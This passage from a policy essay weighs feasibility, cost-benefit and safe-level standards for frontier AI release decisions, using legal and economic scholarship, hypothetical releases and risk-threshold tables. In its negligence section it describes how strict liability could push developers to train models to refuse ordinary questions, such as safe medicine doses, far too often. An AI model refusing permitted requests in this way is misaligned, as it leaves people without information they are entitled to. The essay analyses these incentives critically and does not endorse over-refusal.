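None of these reasons gives weight to an industry's profits for their own sake. By Keating's account, a bankruptcy is normally a loss and not a harm, so it cannot justify giving someone brown lung. But its effect on people who need the work or the product can count. Whether an industry can afford a precaution is therefore only indirect evidence of what matters morally.

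Waisman argues that a regulator may stop at the feasible limit only if the industry is still worth having despite its remaining risks. That judgment has to consider both total well-being and the treatment of the people most exposed. If the industry fails this test, it should close. Waisman warns that profit is a poor guide here, because companies do not pay for much of the harm they cause. That warning applies strongly to a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed what a developer could pay.

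### The premises applied to frontier AI

Driesen, Keating and Waisman wrote about factories, farms and refineries, so applying their arguments to frontier AI is an inference. Much of their reasoning carries over easily. A developer can spread the cost of testing and filters over its customers and investors, while the harm those precautions prevent would be people's deaths. All three would therefore probably require many precautions that a cost-benefit test would reject. Their arguments are harder to apply when developers show that the next precaution would end the industry.

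Even then, the argument supports lawmakers adopting a feasibility limit more clearly than it supports a company adopting one. Driesen defends the limit partly because elected representatives chose it, and Keating concludes that a reasonable legislature is free to adopt it. A developer that decides for itself that it cannot afford a safeguard does not have a legislature's authority.

The premise about livelihoods doesn't fit frontier AI well. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control could kill people anywhere, and hardly any of them work for an AI developer. Waisman imagines a television factory that releases chemicals into a stream where poor people, who own no televisions and have no connection to the industry, fish for food. If a factory worker dies, the company can tell the family that the worker was better off with the job and its risks than without either. If a fisherman dies, the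 company can tell the family only that closing the factory would have hurt someone else more. Waisman thinks the second justification is much weaker, and that an industry may often have to close if it neither saves lives nor confines its risks to those who benefit.

Most people exposed to an AI catastrophe are somewhere between the factory worker and the fisherman. Many gain something from using AI models, but few would lose their livelihood if a developer cancelled its next release. Infants and people without internet access get little or nothing from the models. The developers' employees depend on the industry, though an AI engineer can probably find other work more easily than a weaver in a town with one mill.

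The number of jobs is also small compared with the possible number of deaths. Driesen's hard case sets 10,000 jobs against one life. In the hypothetical AI release described earlier, 40,000 expected deaths remained after both precautions, assuming the event would kill everyone. To match Driesen's ratio, the AI industry would have to employ 400 million people. Driesen does not present 10,000 jobs as the number needed to justify a death, and reasonable people might accept fewer. But an industry with a few hundred thousand employees would have fewer than ten jobs for each expected death.

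Driesen gives another reason for tolerating weak rules in an industry that cannot afford strict ones. Most pollution problems have many sources, so a regulator can often compensate for weak rules in one industry by being stricter with industries that can afford it. This approach would not work for a catastrophe that a single model could cause. If one developer released a model that helped someone start a pandemic, excellent safeguards at every other company would not prevent it.

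The premise that society cannot do without the activity is a better argument for keeping existing AI models than for releasing new ones. If a government ordered companies to switch off every model that hospitals, schools and software firms already use, the disruption would be serious, and it would grow as more organisations came to rely on the technology. But nobody outside the developer relies on an unreleased model, so a regulator who blocks its release denies people an improvement without taking away something they depend on.

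However, society can become dependent on a model soon after its release. Once businesses have reorganised their work around it, its developer can argue that society cannot do without it, even though society managed without it a year earlier. Keating accepts that accidents of history can make an industry indispensable. Cotton mills and refineries had been operating for generations before Congress passed the modern safety laws, so society already depended on them when regulators began applying those laws. With frontier AI, regulators can still decide before each release whether to let people become dependent on the model. A rule that excused the risks of any model people had come to depend on would reward the developers who released their models fastest.

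Keating's argument about fairness between industries works only if the industries are alike. Cotton mills and refineries both injure some of the people in and around them, so a regulator who closed one for that reason would have trouble explaining why the other could stay open. Very few activities could kill millions of people in one event. A rule against imposing that risk might prohibit some research on dangerous pathogens, but it would not affect mills, farms or refineries. Burning petroleum also harms people all over the world, as developers could point out, but that harm builds up over decades, which gives governments time to respond.

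The possibility of extinction weakens the comparison. Keating would tolerate tiny risks because eliminating them would mean ending all activity, and larger risks where the alternative is losing major industries. In both cases, people keep more of what they need by accepting the risk. Human extinction would end every activity, including frontier AI, so it would cause the loss that the industry's exemption was meant to prevent.

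This doesn't settle the matter, because a developer would be choosing a chance of extinction over the certain loss of an industry. If the chance were insignificant, even a safe-level standard would allow the release. If it were significant, Keating's test would require a benefit of comparable importance, and it is hard to see how the survival of one industry could qualify.

Comparing people one at a time also has a serious weakness here. It stops many small gains from outweighing one grave harm, as in the technician's case, but it can fail to distinguish one grave harm from a billion. Waisman suggests that, as a matter of fairness, sparing one worker the certain loss of a job could justify exposing one fisherman to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Comparing the worker with each person on Earth in turn would give the same answer every time, so a developer could expose everyone to that risk to save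 one job, even though eight million people would be expected to die.

Waisman avoids this result by also counting total well-being, which can override the comparison when a very large group bears the risk. This correction is sensible, but it would decide almost every important case involving frontier AI, so the defence would depend mainly on how many people the technology helped and how many it might kill.

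### What the next model might be worth

Developers can reply that their next model would bring far more than the AI equivalent of a higher crop yield. It might help researchers find treatments for diseases that kill millions, and raise incomes in countries where people still die for lack of food or medicine. Keating's test can accommodate both benefits, because better health is as important as the health put at risk, and extra income matters more when it pays for necessities.

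Waisman considers a case of this kind, adapted from one by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A safety rule would save 5,000 lives and cost an industry $2 billion, but the expense would make the industry collapse. At $400,000 per life saved, the rule seems worth its cost. But suppose the industry makes vaccines, and 10,000 people would die of disease without it. The rule would then cause more deaths than it prevented, so the regulator should accept the feasible limit.

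The numbers for AI could look similar. About 60 million people die in the world each year. A model that prevented one in a thousand of those deaths would save 60,000 people a year, and within a year it would have saved more than the 40,000 expected to die in the extinction version of the invented release. Nobody can show in advance that a particular model would do this. But nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe either, and a regulator who counts uncertain harms should count uncertain benefits too. (The figure of 40,000 leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which would matter a great deal to some people.)

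Growing dependence on AI strengthens the reply. If hospitals come to use models for diagnosis and companies use them to repair security flaws, the collapse of the industry could lead to deaths as well as job losses at a few developers.

The vaccine argument works only under Waisman's condition that there is no other way to provide the same benefit without the same risk. If the vaccine industry closes, the vaccines disappear, but the medical benefits of a new AI model might come instead from an existing model, a specialised system available only to researchers, or the same model after more testing. In the last case, the harm done by caution is the lives lost during the delay.

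A delay can be justified even if many people die because of it. In the extinction version of the invented release, the first precaution alone leaves 400,000 expected deaths, and adding the second, a delay with restricted access, reduces the number to 40,000. If each year of delay led to 60,000 deaths, the delay could last six years before it caused more deaths than it prevented. The break-even point would come sooner if the initial risk were smaller or the model were more useful.

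Large benefits also weaken the case for letting the developer's finances decide the question. Waisman mentions a suggestion from the legal scholar Barbara Fried that a government could subsidise safety measures in a life-saving industry that cannot afford them. The public would keep the benefit without accepting the avoidable risk. If frontier AI is as valuable as its developers believe, governments have a strong reason to pay for safeguards that the companies cannot afford, and they may well be able to do so.

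Suppose, finally, that the next safeguard would bankrupt each of two AI industries and that no government will pay for it. One industry's models help scientists develop medicines, and the other's write more persuasive advertisements. Both carry the same remaining risk. A standard based only on feasibility would let both continue, even though only the first has a benefit comparable to the deaths it might cause.

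## The case for weighing costs against benefits

A cost-benefit test would treat those two AI industries differently, because it takes account of what each produces. *Against Feasibility Analysis* (Masur and Posner, 2010) argues that regulators who look at what an industry can afford overregulate when they make a rich industry buy precautions worth less than they cost, and underregulate when they let a fragile industry go on doing more harm than good. Posner suggested in a blog post of the same name that neither supporters nor opponents of regulation should like feasibility analysis.

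Supporters of weighing costs against benefits would call Precaution B in the hypothetical release, the long delay with restricted access, overregulation. It costs $4 billion and saves an expected 45 lives, or about $89 million per life. A government that could save lives elsewhere for $14.2 million each could save about 280 with the same money. Driesen doubts that the money would be spent that usefully. If a regulator relaxes a rule, buyers may spend what they save on life-saving surgery or on addictive drugs, and a typical cost-benefit analysis doesn't distinguish between the two.

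### The chromium figures

One of Masur and Posner's two case studies is OSHA's rule on hexavalent chromium. Driesen compiled the following figures from their article. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the risk and about how much to discount future benefits.

| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 to 288 | 109 to 112 |
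| 10 | 25 to 584 | 165 to 170 |
| 5 (OSHA's choice) | 36 to 896 | 273 to 282 |
| 1 | 53 to 1,382 | 552 to 570 |
| 0.5 | 57 to 1,496 | 996 to 1,033 |
| 0.25 | 60 to 1,587 | 1,762 to 1,815 |

Using the low estimate of benefits, OSHA's limit cost almost eight times what it was worth. Using the high estimate, the limit was too weak, because tightening it to 1 microgram would have cost another $279 million and brought another $486 million in benefits. The rule can therefore serve as an example of regulation that is too strict or too weak. Masur and Posner concluded that the best limit was probably between 1 and 10 micrograms, a range that includes the limit OSHA chose.

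Driesen objects that some defenders of cost-benefit analysis assume what they are trying to prove. They define overregulation as regulation that costs more than it is worth, and underregulation as the reverse, so any other standard is bound to fail. But whether regulators should balance total costs against total benefits is the question in dispute.

This is a good reply to the charge of overregulation. A regulator who would rather have every television buyer pay $10 than let a worker die of cancer has made a moral choice, and cost-benefit analysis cannot show that the choice is mistaken. Driesen also notes that Masur and Posner switch between two tests, whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs and whether it has the greatest net benefit of all the options. On the high estimates, five of the six chromium limits pass the first test, but only the 1 microgram limit passes the second.

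Driesen adds that cost-benefit analysis gives regulators less guidance than feasibility does. For every limit except the strictest, the estimated cost falls within the range of estimated benefits, so the figures can't show whether the rule is worth having. Feasibility pointed clearly to 5 micrograms, because OSHA expected anything stricter to destroy at least one industry. But that answer isn't necessarily a good one, because it depended heavily on the electroplaters' thin profit margins, which have no bearing on how dangerous chromium is.

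Masur and Posner also complain that an agency can change what is feasible by redrawing the boundaries of an industry. Driesen replies that boundaries can change cost-benefit results too, and cites a case about asbestos. Phasing out asbestos products would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved, according to figures from a federal appeals court. When the court considered asbestos pipe separately, the cost rose to between $43 million and $76 million per life saved. An analyst could produce similar differences for frontier AI by assessing a safeguard across all of a company's models or only in the product where it is most expensive.

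### An industry that is not worth its risks

The objection that a feasibility standard regulates too little matters more for frontier AI, and calling the objection circular is a weaker reply here. Even Keating concedes that feasibility is the laxer standard when an activity is not worth its risks. The invented industry can show how large the difference between the standards might be, even without a risk of extinction.

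Suppose the industry still has $100 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit, and its customers would have paid $50 billion more than they do. The release is then worth $60 billion to the industry and its customers combined. This time the event would kill 100 million people, and without precautions it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Precautions A and B cost the same as before and reduce the risk by the same proportions.

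| Precautions taken | Expected deaths | Value of those deaths | Value of the release after paying for precautions | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $1,420 billion | $60 billion | –$1,360 billion |
| A | 50,000 | $710 billion | $59.5 billion | –$650.5 billion |
| A and B | 5,000 | $71 billion | $55.5 billion | –$15.5 billion |
| No release | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A feasibility standard requires both precautions and then allows the release, because the industry still earns $5.5 billion. A cost-benefit standard prohibits it. One can think prohibition is better without accepting Masur and Posner's theory. Keating's own test would also rule out the release, unless its benefits were as important to someone as the 5,000 lives. Driesen is troubled that a harmful industry might get lax rules because it can't afford strict ones, but is also troubled by widespread closures.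 For an industry like this one, it is hard to see why the closures should count for more.

Now suppose a Precaution C would cost $6 billion and remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The industry has only $5.5 billion of profit left and can't raise its prices because of foreign competitors, so a feasibility standard wouldn't require it to take the precaution. Yet Precaution C would save another 4,500 expected lives, worth $63.9 billion, and would turn society's loss of $15.5 billion into a gain of $42.4 billion. A regulator who weighed costs against benefits would tell the industry to pay for the precaution or cancel the release. As Masur and Posner complain, the feasibility standard lets a fragile industry go on doing avoidable harm, in this case worth more than ten times what the precaution would cost.

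The conclusion still depends on a guess about probability. If the initial chance of the event were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the release with Precautions A and B would leave society $20 billion better off.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

Economists have also weighed costs against benefits for AI as a whole. *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, considers a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. In a later talk, Jones (2025) said that standard economics implies the largest risk worth taking is 33% under one common assumption about the value of extra income, and 2% or less under others.

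These limits come from comparing the value of a person's remaining life without the technology, V₀, with its value if they have the technology and survive, V₁. If the chance of extinction is δ, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − δ) × V₁ is greater than V₀, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − V₀/V₁. A limit of 33% means that the technology would make the rest of a person's life about one and a half times as valuable, while a limit of 2% means that the rest of their life would be only 2% more valuable.

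These answers differ so much because of the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Economists usually write it as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even unlimited consumption would add a finite amount of well-being.

In later work, Jones values an average American's remaining 40 years of life at 180 times a year's consumption, which makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. The table uses this figure to illustrate how much the value of a year of life would improve if consumption suddenly rose.

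| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 51% | 20% | 11% |
| Hundredfold | 102% | 22% | 11% |
| Thousandfold | 154% | 22% | 11% |

The gains in Jones's model are smaller than this, because the new wealth arrives gradually and people would have become richer anyway. Still, the table helps show why only people with a γ of about 1 would accept a large chance of extinction for growth. People should also accept less risk if life is worth more to them. If each year of life were worth nine years of consumption instead of 4.5, every percentage in the table would halve. As Jones puts it, people in rich countries need more years to enjoy what they have more than they need a fourth flat-screen television.

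AI might provide those years too, which changes the result. Jones finds that even people with a γ of 3 should accept a 25% chance of extinction if the technology would halve death rates. Rough arithmetic gives the same figure. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the year before. The value of the person's remaining life is then one year's well-being divided by 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the divisor to 1.5%, which makes the remaining life a third more valuable and justifies a 25% risk.

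Jones reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills them, so only the total risk matters. That may be true for someone who cares only about their own survival. But when cancer kills someone, their children and their country carry on, and people can still be born afterwards. A calculation based on individual risk leaves out much of what makes extinction worse than many separate deaths.

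In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In Jones's model, with a γ of 2 or 3, either risk is too high to accept if AI brings only growth, but acceptable if AI also halves death rates. A cost-benefit analyst therefore has to predict how much AI will lower death rates before deciding whether the risk is worth taking.

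In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume a curvature above 1, which makes faster growth much less valuable. They acknowledge that this kind of model has a weakness, because a single number determines both how people trade present against future consumption and how much extinction risk they will accept. Someone could easily be flexible about when they consume but cautious about extinction.

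Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few people with an unusually high tolerance for risk may decide whether to deploy the technology. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, a developer could do an honest cost-benefit analysis using its own preferences and accept a risk more than ten times as large as the public would. The cost-benefit standard doesn't support leaving that calculation to the developer.

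These limits also apply to all releases combined, not to each one. Suppose the benefits that justify a 2% risk arrive through twenty successive models. The acceptable risk per release then averages only about 0.1%. A regulator who compared the risk of each release with the benefits of the whole technology could approve twenty risks of 2%, which together give a 33% chance of extinction.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

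In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop the technology and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. A comparison with Covid-19 prompted the paper. During the pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

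How much society should spend depends on the size of the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, Jones's formula is:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones first uses cautious guesses to estimate how much society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. The guesses are that a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so on these guesses society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

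The full model gives a larger figure. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. Even with safety spending this ineffective, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If the risk is half as large, or a life is valued half as much, the figure falls to 8.3%. In some scenarios, society should spend nothing, mostly because the risk is low and spending hardly reduces it. The published version of Jones's paper concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

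For the United States, 1% of output is about $290 billion a year, nearly three times the revenue of the hypothetical AI industry. No feasibility standard could require an industry of that size to pay so much. Jones's result is about how much society as a whole should spend, not who should pay. But it suggests that the risk could warrant far more spending than an AI industry can afford.

The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption about how effective the spending would be, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety spending would reduce the risk. In the invented release, Precaution A halved the risk for $0.5 billion. If real safeguards were that cheap, society could spend far less than Jones recommends, and a developer would have very little excuse for leaving them out.

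### The problem of fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more basic objection to this kind of calculation in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. Cost-benefit analysts multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. This works when enormous losses are so unlikely that they add little to the total. Weitzman argued that with few past disasters to learn from, analysts can't be confident that probabilities fall that quickly as losses grow. If they fall slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail" and the worst outcomes dominate the total.

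Suppose an AI event that kills a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and that an event ten times as deadly is always one-fifth as likely. The million-death event contributes 100 expected deaths, and events that kill 10 million, 100 million and a billion people contribute 200, 400 and 800. More than half of the 1,500 expected deaths come from the least likely event, about which the analyst has the least evidence. In Weitzman's model, the expected loss can be infinite. The usual utility functions imply that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so people should give up almost everything they have to avoid a tiny chance of losing it all.

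William Nordhaus, another climate economist, was among those who replied that the infinite result depends on that last assumption. People cross roads and drive to work despite some risk of death, so they don't behave as if the worst outcome were infinitely bad. If an analyst gives the worst outcome a large but finite value, the total becomes finite too. Jones does this in his models by treating extinction as the loss of everyone's remaining life and putting a price on that loss.

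This reply saves the method, but the result still depends heavily on how quickly the odds fall as disasters get larger. If events ten times as deadly were twenty times less likely instead of five times, the expected deaths in the example would fall from 1,500 to fewer than 190. A developer might learn something about the chance of a small disaster from a safety test, but can't learn from it how much less likely larger ones are.

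### Negligence as a cost-benefit test

Courts can apply something like a cost-benefit standard to AI developers without any new law. Under negligence law, anyone whose activity could foreseeably injure others must take reasonable care, and judges often decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding frontier developers liable. Many other legal scholars prefer strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its models cause however careful it had been.

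Ramakrishnan's main argument is that strict liability may lead a developer to withhold things that do more good than harm. The developer bears the full cost of the harm but receives only part of the benefit, because people who don't pay it also benefit. For example, people often want to know how much of a common medicine is safe to take. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would have good reason to train its model to refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified.

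Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise developers for the good they do. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not its model answered the question. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would work, and that would be very hard to administer.

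The same reasoning applies to some dangerous capabilities. A model that finds security flaws may help a few attackers and many more defenders, and a court that considers only the attacks would discourage its release. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law is also about fairness between the person who causes an injury and the person who suffers it, but thinks it plausible that total harms and benefits matter far more when the risk is something like a biological catastrophe. This reasonably answers Keating's objection that cost-benefit analysis ignores the separateness of persons, at least when one option could kill millions of people.

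But negligence law has serious limits as a way to prevent catastrophes. One is insolvency, because no developer can pay out more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns below add the expected harm to the cost of each programme, first for society and then for the developer, which would lose everything it owns if the harm occurred.

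| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic one. Negligence can improve on this if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. A developer could then pay $50 million for the advanced programme and escape liability, which is less than the $60 million it can expect to lose with the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but a developer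 that thinks only about liability won't spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, and nobody could sue it if the event killed everyone.

Negligence law may also not cover the decision to carry on an activity. Courts normally ask how carefully someone drove, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that a careful developer could escape liability for a harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, and thinks a court could treat releasing a model with substantial remaining risk as a failure of care in itself. The disagreement matters for the altered industry, which took Precautions A and B and still did more harm than good. If courts examine only the precautions, they will let it continue, just as a feasibility standard would.

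Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from investigating new dangers and publishing what they find, because a plaintiff may later use that evidence against them. Any cost-benefit test needs an estimate of the probability of harm, and frontier AI developers are usually best placed to make one. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks properly, with negligence law as a backstop.

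## The case for a limit on risk whatever the cost

A safe-level rule requires only an estimate of the risk, while a cost-benefit test also requires a price for the lives at stake and the cost of each precaution. Under a safe-level rule, a developer therefore cannot justify omitting a safeguard by saying it cannot afford it. American regulators have applied such rules to food and air for decades, with mixed results.

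### Laws that leave out cost

The Food Quality Protection Act requires a "reasonable certainty" that pesticide residues will harm nobody, regardless of the value of the crops that farmers would lose. The standard protects the most vulnerable people as well as the average person. Keating explains that the Environmental Protection Agency must count a person's exposure from every food and every other known source, then allow an extra margin for infants and children, normally a factor of ten. If studies suggested that people could safely take in 100 micrograms of a pesticide a day, the agency would have to assume that a child could tolerate only 10 from all sources together.

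The Clean Air Act treats common pollutants such as ozone and soot in the same way. The agency must set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". When it tightened the standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, industry groups and several states sued, arguing that it should have considered the cost. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The industry groups had argued that a very strict standard could itself damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depended on them. Justice Scalia accepted that this could happen, but wrote that Congress had known it too and had told the agency to consider costs in other parts of the Act and not in this one. Congress therefore chose to exclude from air quality standards the harm that closures do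 to workers, which is the main reason Driesen and Keating give for stopping at the feasible limit.

Cost does matter at a later stage. The standard applies to the air over a whole region, and each state decides which polluters must cut their emissions to meet it. A state can let a factory that is expensive to clean up make smaller cuts if others make larger ones.

The case also raised the question of how strict a limit a regulator should set if it ignores cost. Scientists know of no level of ozone that is harmless to everyone, so the statute could seem to require a limit of zero. A lower court had ruled against the agency partly because the agency had not explained what principle it used to choose among levels above zero. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that Congress could leave the judgement to the agency. Justice Breyer added that the Act does not require the agency to eliminate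 all risk, and gives it enough flexibility to avoid standards that would ruin industry. A regulator barred from considering cost can therefore still avoid extreme results by deciding which health effects are serious enough to count.

The Act's one-in-a-million figure for cancer-causing pollutants applies only after factories have installed the technology-based controls the Act requires. The agency must then review the remaining risk, and act again if the most exposed person's risk is still one in a million or higher. Using the most exposed person prevents a low average from hiding a high risk to someone who lives beside the factory.

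Keating interprets 1 in a million as the threshold between insignificant and significant risk. In practice, the agency treats the figure only as a reason for further review, and has accepted risks of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. A federal appeals court allowed this approach in 2008. The American rule therefore works much like the British limits on tolerable risk.

### Why strict laws still allow small risks

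Congress has tried setting a risk limit of zero. From 1958, the Delaney clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose, and it covered pesticide residues in many processed foods. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the clause forbade residues that posed almost no risk. It could also keep out a new pesticide that was safer than the ones farmers already used. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

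Keating tolerates small risks because people need freedom to act as well as physical safety, and nobody can farm, build or drive without some chance of killing someone. One in a million is also small compared with the dangers people already live with. Keating puts an American's yearly chance of dying in a car accident at about 1 in 9,160. Over 70 years that is roughly 1 in 130, more than 7,000 times the Clean Air Act's one in a million. That threshold is partly arbitrary, and Keating admits it helps that the number is round.

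Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on the other risks people already face. Petrol tanks are probably more dangerous on motorcycles than in cars, yet Keating considers the risk of a tank explosion more significant in a small family car. A motorcyclist has accepted many other serious dangers, while the family bought a car to be reasonably safe. By the same reasoning, a small chance of human extinction should count for more than an equally small chance of cancer. About 1 American in 540 dies of cancer each year, so an extra one-in-a-million risk is tiny by comparison, whereas extinction has no familiar background rate to compare a new risk with.

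Even so, the limit for extinction can't be zero. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström would not object to an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

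A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is a much harder case. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

### A limit for each person and a limit for each event

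The hypothetical release described earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people if the developer takes no precautions. It would still meet a one-in-a-million limit on individual risk, because each person's chance of dying from it is only 1 in 80 million.

But Congress chose the one-in-a-million figure with factories in mind. If a chemical plant exposes each of its 5,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of deaths is 0.005. If everyone on Earth faces the same risk, the expected number is 8,000. A limit of one in a million per person therefore permits some alarming risks when they fall evenly on everyone.

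| Deaths if the event happens | Highest chance of the event that the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 125 |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,500 |
| 4 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 1 million |

Few people would call a product safe if it had a 1 in 125 chance of killing a million people. Regulators of other dangerous industries noticed this problem long ago. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits used in industries such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power, and finds that many regulators set one limit on individual risk and another on societal risk. American nuclear regulators, for example, consider the risk to individuals within a mile of a power plant and to the whole population within 50 miles.

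Regulators largely agree on individual risk, and many set the limit at one in a million a year, but their limits on societal risk vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow 1 in 100 billion. If an AI regulator copied its societal limit from another industry, the figure could therefore vary by a factor of 100,000 depending on which rules it chose.

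Some regulators also become stricter as the possible death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and the allowed chance falls a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to a million deaths, the limit would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a quadrillion.

The hypothetical release fails all these tests. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, and the British transport rules treat that chance as unacceptable even for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

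Two reasons favour a separate and stricter limit on mass-death events from frontier AI. When many small accidents happen, a regulator can see that a risk estimate was wrong and correct it, but has no such chance before a single huge accident. A huge accident may also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors would need. For moderate accidents, it is reasonable to argue that regulators should count only expected deaths, because a thousand people who die separately lose as much as a thousand who die together.

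For extinction, the two kinds of limit are the same, so the developer can no longer make the risk look small by dividing it among eight billion people. Anyone who also counts future generations would want an even lower limit. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean 10 billion expected deaths. But Häggström now considers that argument impractical and unnecessary, since everyone alive today is also at risk.

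### Limits proposed for frontier AI

By 2024, leading AI companies had begun to publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues observed that the companies had not said how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. A capability threshold does not specify this, because the harm also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed risk thresholds, which would specify the acceptable risk directly. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of criminal damage.

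They did not want release decisions to rest on such a number alone, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which testers can check more easily. They would also let the risk thresholds reflect the benefits of AI and the cost of precautions, which a safe-level statute would not allow.

Koessler and colleagues also show why the scope of a limit matters. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If an AI regulator set separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a developer could meet each limit and still impose about three times the risk that any one of them allowed.

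Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the companies' differing thresholds into common minimum standards. For misuse, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each success causes, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For example, if criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the yearly harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, and the model is responsible for the extra $125 million. They then adjust this estimate for who can access the model and how. It can be higher for published weights than for a public service, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and it is lower for access by trusted users.

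The results vary by type of risk. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues can produce a figure, but many of its inputs are their own illustrative guesses. Even the harm cybercrime does without AI is uncertain, and they use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For automated AI research, they limit how far a model may speed up AI progress and do not estimate the harm. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. This gap is serious because an engineered pandemic is one of the main ways someone could use a model to kill millions of people.

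Expected harm is also a poor unit for a limit on catastrophes. Ten thousand frauds that cost $100,000 each do $1 billion of harm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion collapse of the power grid has the same expected harm. A limit on expected harm treats them alike. Regulators of nuclear plants and tunnels set separate limits for large accidents to avoid this.

Other proposals set one limit for AI as a whole. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. That is 20,000 times the Clean Air Act's one in a million. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept this much risk because many other things could destroy humanity and AI might prevent them.

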